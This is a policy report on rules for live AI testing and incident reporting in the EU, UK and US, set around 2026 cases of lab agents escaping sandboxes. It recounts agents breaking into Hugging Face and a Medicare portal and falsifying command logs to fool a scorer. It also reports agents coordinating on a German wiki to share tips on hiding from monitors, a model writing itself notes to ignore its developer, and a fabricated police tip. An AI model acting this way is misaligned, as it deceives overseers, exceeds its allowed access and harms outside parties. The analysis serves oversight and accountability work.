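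Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. The testing rules already apply. Until the postponed duties take effect, a company that follows Article 60 may face stricter conditions while testing a credit system than after launching it, which gives companies a perverse incentive to skip the trial.

### Chatbots and agents that fall outside the EU's approval rules

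Article 60 does not cover a general chatbot, unless someone intends it for a high-risk use, or an evaluation of how well a general-purpose model can hack. The Act's rules for general-purpose models require notification rather than permission. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the criteria for "systemic risk", which depend largely on the computing power used to train it. The notice concerns the model, so the developer does not have to announce the tests it then runs.

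It is also unclear how far these rules apply before a model is released. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that models a company never releases may still fall under the Act. An introductory passage of the Act gives this some support, because it suggests exempting models used purely internally only if that use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect the rights of people in the EU. An agent that breaks into a server holding Europeans' data could well affect those rights.

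The EU's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the Hugging Face break-in and the three organisations whose systems Anthropic's models had entered. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a report by Euronews, says the Office considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that lawyers disagree. Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) found similar doubts among legal experts, although the EU maintains that its regulators have the tools they need.

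According to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026), Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Office might open formal proceedings that month or in January. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A fine could make developers more careful, but it would not require them to ask permission before the next test.

The Office would also struggle to review many tests in advance. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission gained the power to demand access to the most advanced models on 2 August, when its evaluation unit had 36 staff. AISI made 122 runs in its July evaluation, and Anthropic's review covered more than 141,000 runs. A unit that size could approve types of test or inspect sandboxes, but not approve individual runs.

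### The UK's AI Live Testing scheme

The UK has no general law that requires permission to test an AI system. Its clearest example of a supervised trial is AI Live Testing, run by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates banks, insurers and other financial firms. The FCA set out the scheme in September 2025 for firms that had moved beyond a prototype and were ready to use their AI systems in UK markets. That December, it announced the first group, which included the banks NatWest, Monzo and Santander, the pensions company Scottish Widows, and some smaller firms.

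Participants discuss with FCA staff how to test a system, what could go wrong for customers, and how to monitor the results. The FCA also brought in Advai, an AI testing specialist, to give technical help. The regulator learns how firms use AI before it has to deal with a failure.

The scheme does not exempt firms from the FCA's rules, and taking part does not mean the FCA has approved the system. If a bank's AI treats customers unfairly during the test, the bank remains responsible. The FCA's older regulatory sandbox, which opened in 2016, allows the FCA to give a new firm limited authorisation for a test or waive some of its own rules, but the FCA cannot waive an Act of Parliament.

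AI Live Testing is also voluntary. A bank that expects awkward questions can run the same trial without joining, so the scheme probably attracts firms that are already fairly careful. The announcement of the first group named the firms but gave no results, so it does not show whether supervision made any test safer. The FCA promised to publish an evaluation of the scheme. To show that supervision made tests safer, the evaluation would have to report tests that firms changed or abandoned because of the FCA's questions, not only successful launches.

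### US federal pilots and Utah's prescription trial

In the United States, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, sets rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. For "high-impact" uses, which significantly affect people's rights or safety, agencies must test the systems before use, assess their likely effects and keep them under human oversight.

The memorandum lets an agency run a pilot programme without meeting all the requirements if the pilot is small and short, and if the agency's chief AI officer certifies it and keeps a central record. The agency should still apply the safeguards where practicable, tell people about the pilot and, where possible, let them choose whether to take part.

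The American memorandum loosens safeguards for pilots, whereas the EU's Article 60 adds conditions because a system is still on trial. The American approach makes sense if the safeguards are expensive and a pilot reaches only a few dozen people. It makes less sense when each person could lose a benefit they live on, because a small pilot limits how many people are harmed but not how badly. The official who certifies the pilot also works for the agency that wants to run it, so the process resembles OpenAI's internal approval more than review by an outside authority. The memorandum does not apply to companies testing their own products.

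A 2024 Utah law created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can agree to relax state rules for a company during a limited, supervised trial. In January 2026, the state announced that an AI system made by the company Doctronic would renew prescriptions for patients with long-term conditions, a decision that normally requires a licensed professional.

The trial covers about 190 common medicines and excludes those with a high risk of abuse, such as opioid painkillers. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system works without that check. Both the state and the company have agreed to this staged rollout. But 250 renewals are too few to rule out rare dangers. By the calculation used earlier for a clean beta, the rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3 in 250, or 1.2%, even if all 250 were faultless. The state therefore needs to keep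 checking a sample after the early reviews end, and the system should pass unusual cases to a doctor.

Utah can relax only its own law, so if the system is a medical device under federal law, the company also needs to satisfy the federal regulator.

### California's permits for driverless cars

California has one of the most developed permit systems for live tests of AI. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and deploying them for general public use. A company that wants to run a taxi service with them also needs permits from the California Public Utilities Commission. The table shows the DMV's main requirements as of 2023.

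| Stage | What the company needed | What the permit allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | A trained driver and $5 million in insurance or equivalent cover | Tests on public roads with someone ready to take over |
| Testing without a driver | A remote link to the car, a plan for dealing with the police and emergency services, and notice to local authorities | Tests with nobody at the wheel, within stated conditions |
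| Deployment | Evidence from testing, a data recorder, and certification that the car could operate safely where the company planned to use it | Use by the public |

Testing companies had to report any collision that caused injury or property damage within ten days. They also filed a yearly report of "disengagements", the times when the software gave up control or a safety driver had to take it. These reports gave the public more information than it usually gets about chatbot tests, but they were a poor way to compare companies. A company that tests on empty suburban roads will report fewer disengagements than one in central San Francisco, even if its software is worse. In April 2025, the DMV proposed revising the rules to also require a minimum number of test miles at each stage.

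Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had passed through all three stages when one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver had hit the woman first and thrown her into the path of the Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment on 24 October. It found the cars unsafe for public operation and said Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, the footage Cruise first showed DMV officials ended before the car dragged the woman. Cruise disputed this account. The company kept its permit for tests with a safety driver, so the suspension in effect returned it to an earlier stage of testing.

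Prior approval did not prevent this injury, which happened less than two months after the Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise to expand its paid service on 10 August. Officials reviewing an application could hardly have listed every sequence of events in which pulling over would be dangerous. But because Cruise needed a permit, an authority could take its cars off the road without first winning a court case or persuading the company. Doing so still took 22 days, partly because officials did not at first understand what had happened. A permit that required the company to hand over the complete recording within a day of any serious injury would have shortened the delay.

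Two days after the suspension, Cruise voluntarily stopped driverless operations in its other cities. Otherwise, those cities would have continued to depend on a company that California had just judged unsafe.

### Four tests under each system

A chatbot update tested on 1% of users, a trial of AI credit decisions, a driverless car trial and a hacking evaluation with internet access would need very different approvals.

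| Test | European Union | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot update on 1% of users | No authority | No authority | No authority |
| AI credit decisions on real applicants | The market surveillance authority, normally the financial supervisor, though silence for 30 days can count as approval | No authority for the AI itself, and AI Live Testing is optional | Generally no authority for a private lender, or the agency's chief AI officer for an exempt federal pilot |
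| Driverless car on public roads | An authority under national law, including any framework adopted under Article 60a | No authority if a person stands ready to take control, but a permit for a passenger service without a driver | The DMV in California, but only a statement to the state in Arizona |
| Agent evaluation with internet access | No authority | No authority | No authority |

For the chatbot update, this result is mostly reasonable. Data protection and consumer law still apply, and the EU prohibits some forms of harmful manipulation whether or not the product is being tested. The legal position would change, even if the underlying model stayed the same, if a company adapted the chatbot to screen job applicants, because the EU treats hiring as a high-risk use.

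The requirements for the credit trial would depend on where it took place. A bank in Paris would need a plan, consent from each applicant and a way to reverse decisions. A bank in London would follow the FCA's ordinary rules and could ask for advice. An American bank would have to obey lending laws, including the duty to tell rejected applicants why they were refused, but would not normally need approval for the AI. A bank with branches in all three places could begin where the rules are lightest, so the first people exposed might be those with the least say in whether they take part.

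Driverless cars need permission for live tests more often than other AI systems, largely because cars were already subject to licences and road rules before they contained AI. In the UK, a government code of practice allows trials on public roads as long as a driver or remote operator is ready to take over. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out a permit scheme for passenger services without a driver.

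None of the three legal systems requires a regulator to approve the agent evaluation. The evaluation doesn't fit a regulated sector such as banking or transport, and existing law regulates AI systems mainly by their intended purpose. But an agent with a browser can reach a bank, a hospital and a volunteer's software project in the same afternoon, whatever its intended purpose.

The agent's developer needs permission from the owners of any computers the agent is supposed to attack, because the UK's Computer Misuse Act and the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibit unauthorised access. But nobody asks permission from the owners of systems the agent is not supposed to reach, and they were the ones harmed in 2026.

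A new rule could require approval for every evaluation with internet access. If it also bound government bodies, it would have covered AISI's July test, which used open access on purpose. It would have missed OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and the exercises built by Irregular, because the companies believed those sandboxes were closed and would not have applied for approval. To cover such cases, the law would have to require approval whenever a developer tests a capable hacking model with reduced safeguards, even if the developer doesn't plan to connect it to the internet.

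### When prior approval is worth the delay

The strongest evidence that delay can cause harm comes from driverless cars that work well. Researchers at Waymo reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles, its driverless cars had about 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had on similar roads. If that is right, keeping such cars off the road also leads to injuries, although the people injured because of the delay can't be identified.

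Waymo's history gives a rough idea of how much difference permits make. It opened a fully driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area of Arizona in October 2020. In California, it received its first permit for driverless testing in October 2018 but could not charge the public for driverless rides throughout San Francisco until August 2023. Permits cannot explain the whole gap, since San Francisco's hills and crowded streets are harder to drive in than Phoenix's suburbs. But even a one-year delay would matter for a technology that prevents most serious crashes.

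Requiring approval can also delay repairs. When ChatGPT became too flattering, OpenAI changed the chatbot's instructions on a Sunday night. A law that made each update wait 30 days would have kept the faulty version in use for another month, unless it exempted emergency fixes and rollbacks. Small companies may also lack a lawyer who can prepare an application while the engineers keep working.

Payment or an apology cannot put right some harms, such as a death or a published medical record. Before a test starts, a reviewer can prevent such harms at little cost by asking for a closed track, a narrower set of permitted websites or a working off-switch.

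A review is worth the wait if it prevents more injuries than the delay allows. Suppose that a system would prevent one serious injury a day once it is in general use, and that a review postpones its release by 30 days. The delay then allows 30 injuries. If the review has a 10% chance of catching a fault that would otherwise injure 400 people, it prevents 40 injuries on average, so it is worth the wait. If the test can affect only 100 people, and the company would find the fault before releasing the system more widely, the review prevents at most ten injuries on average and isn't worth the wait.

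The delay is often shorter than the review, because an authority can read the plan while engineers finish their laboratory tests. If the review in the example added only five days, it would have to prevent just over five injuries. The benefit can also be much smaller than the calculation assumes, because the reviewer may have little chance of spotting the fault. Cruise, for example, passed several reviews with a dangerous fault.

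A company can reasonably test most chatbot updates without prior permission, because it can limit the number of users and withdraw an update quickly. The EU's system may suit a credit trial, provided that someone reads the test plan. A driverless car needs approval because a mistake can kill someone who never agreed to the test.

A hacking evaluation with reduced safeguards should be treated like the car, because limiting the number of runs does not limit the number of people an agent can reach. Delaying the evaluation would usually do the public little harm, since it is not itself a useful service, although a long wait could hold back a useful model or leave a dangerous ability undiscovered. An authority could keep the wait short by approving a developer's test environment once, then requiring a new check whenever the developer changes the environment or brings in a more capable model. A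 failure to reply should not count as approval, because an authority with too few staff to answer within 30 days probably also has too few to notice when an agent escapes the test environment.

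## Duties to report when a test goes wrong

No authority has to approve a hacking evaluation in advance, so officials and the people whose systems an agent enters usually hear about a failure only if the developer tells them. In most of the 2026 incidents, no US law clearly required the developer to tell anyone.

### Authorities, affected parties and the public

An incident report can go to an authority, to the affected parties or to the public. An authority can investigate, compare incidents at several companies and warn others who run the same software. An affected party, such as the owner of a server that an agent entered, can change the passwords, fix the flaw and check what the agent took. The public can judge whether developers keep their promises and can press for new laws. Publication may also reach victims the developer has not identified.

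A duty to tell one audience does little for the others. California requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report certain incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, but KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that this is not the same as telling the public. If an AI agent enters someone's server during a test and the office keeps the report to itself, the server's owner won't know which passwords to change. If the developer warns only the owner, no regulator will learn that the same agent has entered other servers. An anonymised public summary may not help either the owner or the regulator.

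Victims, authorities and the public also need reports at different speeds. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to change some exposed credentials before it had worked out that its own agents were probably behind the break-in. That was the right order, because a victim can act on an incomplete warning. An authority can usually wait a little longer for a fuller account, and the public may have to wait until someone has fixed the flaw, since an early announcement could help other attackers exploit it.

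Ordinary data-breach laws put the duty to report on the company that was hacked. KQED reports that California has such a rule, but that public reporting of AI escapes is not compulsory. Under a rule like California's, any duty to report the July break-in would fall on Hugging Face, the victim, rather than on the company whose agents broke in. Victims can also report only what they have noticed, and some of the victims in 2026 had noticed nothing.

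### "Critical safety incidents" in three US states

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary from the Institute for Law and AI, note that the three laws define the term identically. It has four categories:

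- A developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

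In California, the developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) puts the maximum penalty for a large developer at $1 million per violation.

Three of the four categories apply only after serious harm. Arnold and Llerena object that a government would hear about a disaster on that scale anyway, so the report would add little, and that officials would want the information before many people are hurt.

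### The Hugging Face incident under this definition

Nobody died or was injured when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The only remaining category is the one for deceptive models, which has three conditions.

One condition of the duty to report is that the agents deceived OpenAI. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought this could be argued either way. The agents had got around restrictions and tried to pass their developer's test with stolen information, but they might simply have used every means available, and no public evidence showed that they had tried to hide what they did. METR and Redwood Research found such evidence in August. Some agents had falsified the record of their own commands, and hundreds had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool a scorer. These findings make the condition much easier to meet.

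The deception must also have occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED described the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI ran. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, noting that OpenAI designed the exercise to bring out hacking skills in a closed environment, not to test whether its agents would deceive it or attack a real company. Their reading fits the wording better. Under the broader reading, a developer could avoid reporting almost any escape that began during a test.

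Finally, the incident must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to satisfy, because the financial harm was limited and a long chain of events separates the break-in from 50 deaths. One could reply that hundreds of agents escaped, coordinated and breached another company, and that a more destructive group could have done the same. The developer is the first to judge whether that makes the increase "material", because it decides whether to file a report.

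Arnold and Llerena see a circular problem here. Officials often need the information a report would give them to tell whether a model was deceptive or whether the public is in more danger. Even when a report is compulsory, the state laws require little more than the date and a short summary.

### What California has done since July

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. He spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings, which are the strongest public evidence of deception.

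A spokesperson for the office later said the law was never meant to cover every security problem at an AI company. Excluding problems such as a stolen laptop is reasonable, but Mission Local found that the law had also not covered the break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told the hearing it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

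SB 53 does require some information about unreleased models. Kodama and Chen explain that when large developers assess catastrophic risk from using their models internally, they must send the office a summary, normally every three months. This could give officials early notice of a dangerous research prototype. But a company that writes fewer or weaker assessments has less to send. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a duty can reward carelessness unless the law also sets minimum standards for the assessments.

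The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that on 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI defined these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It made the request in the final days of the legislative session, and had not supported SB 53 until after the governor signed it.

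Lawmakers returned to the subject in October, when a committee questioned AI executives at a hearing (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, still listed getting the government enough information on serious incidents among the things California needed to do.

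On 7 December, legislators introduced a package of bills that includes safety standards, emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Bauer-Kahan's bill, AB 1, would rewrite SB 53, place independent safety auditors inside the companies and strengthen enforcement. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, it would also cover models trained with a tenth of the computing power that SB 53 requires, and it has sections on critical safety incidents. He strongly supports the bill and expects something similar to pass. Until then, developers in California can keep using the current definition, which did not cover the Hugging Face break-in.

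### The EU's deadlines and the models they may not cover

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk to report any serious incident to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act doesn't specify a number of days, but the EU's code of practice does for companies that have signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta has not signed and has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

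| Rule | Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
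| EU code of practice | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The code requires much more detail than the American laws do. Kodama and Chen note that a company must update the AI Office at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must explain the root cause, the chain of events and the repairs. Companies must report a cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt, so the Hugging Face break-in falls under the code far more clearly than under SB 53.

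It is unclear whether the Act covers a model that its developer never releases. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the duties in Article 55 begin once a company places a model on the market, and the main model in the Hugging Face break-in never reached the market. About 5% of the attacking agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the answer may depend on whether that model was on the EU market in July and whether its small share of the attack is enough to trigger the duties. On this reading, a developer that tests its most dangerous models without selling them could have fewer reporting duties than one that sells a weaker model.

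### The German wiki

For about two months in the spring, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a German programming wiki, as a message board. Anyone could edit the site, but it was almost abandoned. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that it had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, and that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts. Other news reports give figures between 15,000 and 18,000.

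The researchers, led by the Nightingale Collective, rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published their findings on 4 September. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the agents had swapped tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, an agent posted a way for the others to find a backup page.

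The activity stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses connected to OpenAI. The researchers took this as a sign that OpenAI's staff had found out and shut the agents down. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but did not say when it learned of the incident.

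Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* reports that OpenAI confirmed its role the day after the researchers published, and wrote that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents. The lack of a standard may explain uncertainty about what to publish, but a company can email a website's moderators without one. It also doesn't explain OpenAI's silence towards Congress. Representative Pat Ryan says that he and a colleague asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company refused to answer.

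On 7 September, the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki. The Commission would not say when it received the report, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported promptly or only after the researchers had published.

It is also unclear which deadline applied. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the incident fits neither of the code's obvious categories, a security breach or serious harm. The agents did not have to break in to edit the wiki, and they stole nothing. But they took up some volunteers' time and practised coordinating out of sight of their developer. Regulators would presumably want to know about that coordination even if it did no measurable damage.

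SB 53's narrow threshold may have made it harder for OpenAI's employees to speak up. The law protects staff who work on risk if they tell the state's attorney general about a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of SB 53. If the law did not require OpenAI to report the wiki, an employee who reported it might have met neither condition. California's general whistleblower law covers more, but it still requires the employee to reasonably believe that someone has broken a law or regulation.

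### The Medicare portal

The best-documented case of late notification is from Australia, where an OpenAI agent that somebody had asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government released on 23 November after a request from Senator Fatima Payman.

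| Date in 2026, Australian time | What happened | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent failed to get restricted data from one health agency, then broke into the Medicare portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff found the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
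| 14 September | Staff began to test whether the flaw was real, and to strengthen the system | 87 |
| 15 September | Staff confirmed the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials had been told | 92 |

OpenAI was responsible for the first 83 days. For up to 54 of them, it apparently did not know what its agent had done, and it found out only by searching the records of billions of old runs. The remaining 29 days are harder to defend. OpenAI may have needed time to check the finding and sort it from many others, but a notice saying that an agent seems to have entered a portal and that details will follow takes only a few minutes to write.

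The government then took nine days to inform its senior officials. The email went unread for about a day and a half, staff did not confirm the flaw until 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard four days after that. The delay slowed the political response more than it slowed the repair, which was under way by 14 September.

OpenAI probably added to the government's delay by writing to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. It described a "security vulnerability", a term that also covers flaws nobody has exploited. Only the body of the email explained that an OpenAI model had used the flaw to read parts of internal files and settings and to create a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records. A developer that knows its agent has been inside a government system should phone the agency's security chief.

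The documents also show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. An affected party can have its own reasons to delay public disclosure, so telling the victim does not guarantee that anyone else will hear. According to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026), the portal was one of at least four Australian government websites that OpenAI's agents had breached.

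### A false tip and more than 100 notices

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed unintended actions on real websites, including a false tip to the police. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had submitted the tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police had marked it as spam but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", Fortune and The Business Times reported in October.

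The tip did little harm, but only because nobody believed it. A false lead in a murder case can waste detectives' time or throw suspicion on an innocent person, but the police can discard it at once if they know a machine made it up. For this kind of incident, a quick message to the affected party is far more useful than a detailed report to a regulator a month later.

OpenAI has had to send far more of these messages. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that the company had notified over 100 organisations by 26 September. The company began with notifications about cases in which its models might have bypassed security controls, made a service unavailable or otherwise harmed a website. None of the cases was as severe as the Hugging Face break-in.

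*OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that the notices cover the use of exposed passwords, commands injected into other people's servers, and "agent spam", OpenAI's term for unwanted posts that a site's owner may have to clean up. OpenAI also found that agents had sent training and evaluation data to outside services, and it removed users' images from hosting sites. Users can therefore be affected too, even if they don't know about the test.

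How a company classifies an incident can determine who is told about it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first understood the break-in mainly as a security problem, and later as a case of misalignment, in which a model pursues a task in ways its developer did not intend. Security teams have long-established procedures for warning the victims of a breach, but none for cases such as an agent filling a stranger's wiki with messages.

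### OpenAI's voluntary standard

OpenAI published a reporting standard on 16 September. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose such behaviour, and Fried and Sabin describe the process. Any employee can flag a case, and safety and alignment teams then place it on one of three tracks:

- Ready for disclosure: OpenAI publishes a report within six business days.
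- Minor investigation: OpenAI publishes within 12 business days.
- Larger investigation: OpenAI takes longer, generally because the case is complex and involves third parties.

An employee who thinks OpenAI should disclose an incident but is overruled can appeal to senior leaders. The company may publish a first notice before it finishes investigating, but security or legal obligations can delay the details.

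The framework covers incidents that no US law covers, including ones that harmed nobody. In one of the first six reports, an unreleased model had written itself instructions to ignore its developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 such notes. In another report, a model looked for leaked access keys on GitHub and invented earnings figures when it could not find the real ones. Researchers at other companies can learn from these reports, which a state emergency office would probably never have received.

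The deadlines are weakest for the incidents where outsiders most need them. A harmless incident inside OpenAI can be made public in six business days, while a break-in at another organisation will usually go on the slow track, which has no fixed limit. A short deadline after review also does not guarantee prompt disclosure, since the earliest of the first six incidents happened in October 2025, about eleven months before the public heard of it. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company hopes the framework will inform shared standards and regulations.

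Telling the public and telling victims also remain separate processes. According to *OpenAI Has Sent Notices of Sketchy AI Behavior to Over 100 Organizations* (McKay, 2026), OpenAI said at the end of September that it was still developing standards for notifying organisations privately and would not publicly disclose every incident.

### Proposals for wider duties

The simplest reform is to lower the threshold for reporting. Its effect would depend on the new wording, as the four best-known cases show. The table applies each rule to the known facts, so most entries are judgements rather than official rulings.

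| Incident | SB 53 now | OpenAI's proposed definition | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Not reportable, according to the state | Reportable | A cybersecurity breach, if the Act covers the model |
| German wiki | Not reportable | Probably not, because anyone could edit the site | No clear category, though OpenAI filed a report |
| Medicare portal | Probably not | Probably, because the agent read internal files | Unclear, because the breach was outside Europe |
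| False tip to Philadelphia police | Probably not | No, because the agent did not breach security | No clear category |

OpenAI's definition would cover break-ins but not agents that deceive, spam or coordinate in public places. Arnold and Llerena want a broader test for reporting, based on whether an incident would change what the government or the public understands about the risks. An incident could do this by being unexpected, revealing advanced abilities in a dangerous field such as hacking, or exposing a security failure. The wiki would easily meet this test, and the false tip might too. Because the test is vague, Arnold and Llerena also want a regulator to have the power to write detailed rules and revise them as some kinds of incident become familiar.

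They also want the duty to cover unreleased models, since developers often run their most capable models internally first, with fewer safeguards. Reports should explain how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions the model had, whether there had been earlier warnings, and how the developer plans to restart. OpenAI published some of this information in its timeline, but it was not required to publish any of it.

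None of this would help a server's owner unless the law also required the developer to notify the people affected. Arnold and Llerena propose letting the government pass information to vulnerable companies, which would be useful when many of them run the same flawed software. The developer would reach a single known victim faster by contacting them directly. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

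Australia may be the first country to make this duty law. The government plans AI-specific laws from 2027, and The Straits Times reports that they may require AI companies to report security breaches by their products. The requirement would be modelled on Australia's existing rule that firms must disclose an intrusion within 72 hours.

If the 72 hours had started when OpenAI recorded the Medicare incident, the company would have had to report it by about 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The rule would not have shortened the 54 days before that, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. To shorten that period, the law would also have to require monitoring while tests run. OpenAI's proposal to California included such a requirement, which may prove more valuable than the reporting duty.

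### Cost, secrecy and reasons not to look

Filing a report is cheap, but finding the incidents to report can be very expensive. McKay reports that OpenAI was searching 50 petabytes of data, that the work would take months, and that the computing alone cost over half a million dollars a day. At that rate, three months of computing would cost about $45 million. A small developer could not afford this, though it would also have far fewer records to search. Monitoring a test as it happens should be much cheaper than reconstructing billions of runs afterwards.

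Reporting also burdens authorities. If every developer reported as many cases as OpenAI has found, a small state office could miss the serious ones among hundreds of spam posts. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for most incidents and a rapid response only for the most severe. They would accept a simple notice first and the details later when a full report would distract engineers from stopping an attack. The developer should still notify the victim immediately, even if the regulator learns of the incident from a quarterly summary.

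Companies also worry about exposing trade secrets, and publishing a flaw can help attackers until someone fixes it. Arnold and Llerena recommend clear rules on confidentiality and would let companies combine and anonymise some reports. Anonymity is reasonable in a report on general trends, but it defeats the purpose of a notice to a victim. Arnold and Llerena also criticise state laws that restrict an agency from sharing what it learns about companies' internal use of AI, because the federal government may be the only body able to act on it.

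The most serious objection to a duty to report is that it gives developers a reason not to look for failures. OpenAI's search has brought it bad publicity, angry governments and its first lawsuit. In July, KQED observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to have disclosed containment failures, and that the others' failure to disclose any did not mean they had none. Meta and Google have since confirmed break-ins by their own models.

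A hypothetical example shows how strong the incentive can be. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its agents have broken into someone's systems. A search would cost $5 million and would certainly find any break-in. Reporting a break-in would cost another $50 million in claims and lost business. If the company doesn't search, there is a 10% chance that an outsider discovers a break-in anyway.

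Expected cost of searching: $5 million + 0.2 × $50 million = $15 million

Expected cost of not searching: 0.2 × 0.1 × $50 million = $1 million

A company that cares only about money would not search. The fine for an incident that outsiders discover first would have to reach $700 million to make searching worthwhile, because 0.02 × ($50 million + $700 million) = $15 million. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

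Raising fines is therefore a poor way to make companies look for incidents. A law could instead require every developer to monitor its tests and keep the records, so that failing to do so is itself a violation. It could also treat a company that finds and promptly reports its own incident more leniently than one whose incident is discovered by an outsider. American aviation has worked this way for decades. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days to a confidential programme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. The leniency should apply only to fines, since the owner of a damaged system needs compensation whether or not the developer was honest about the incident.

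## Who is liable for harm done during a test

Once the owner of a damaged system learns whose agent caused the damage, American law provides several ways to hold the developer to account. They differ in who can bring a case and what that person has to prove.

| | Criminal charge | Civil claim for negligence | Regulatory enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who brings it | A prosecutor | The person or company harmed | A regulator or attorney general |
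| What they must prove | For hacking, intentional access without authorisation | A duty of care, a breach of it, causation and damage | In California, an unlawful, unfair or misleading business practice |
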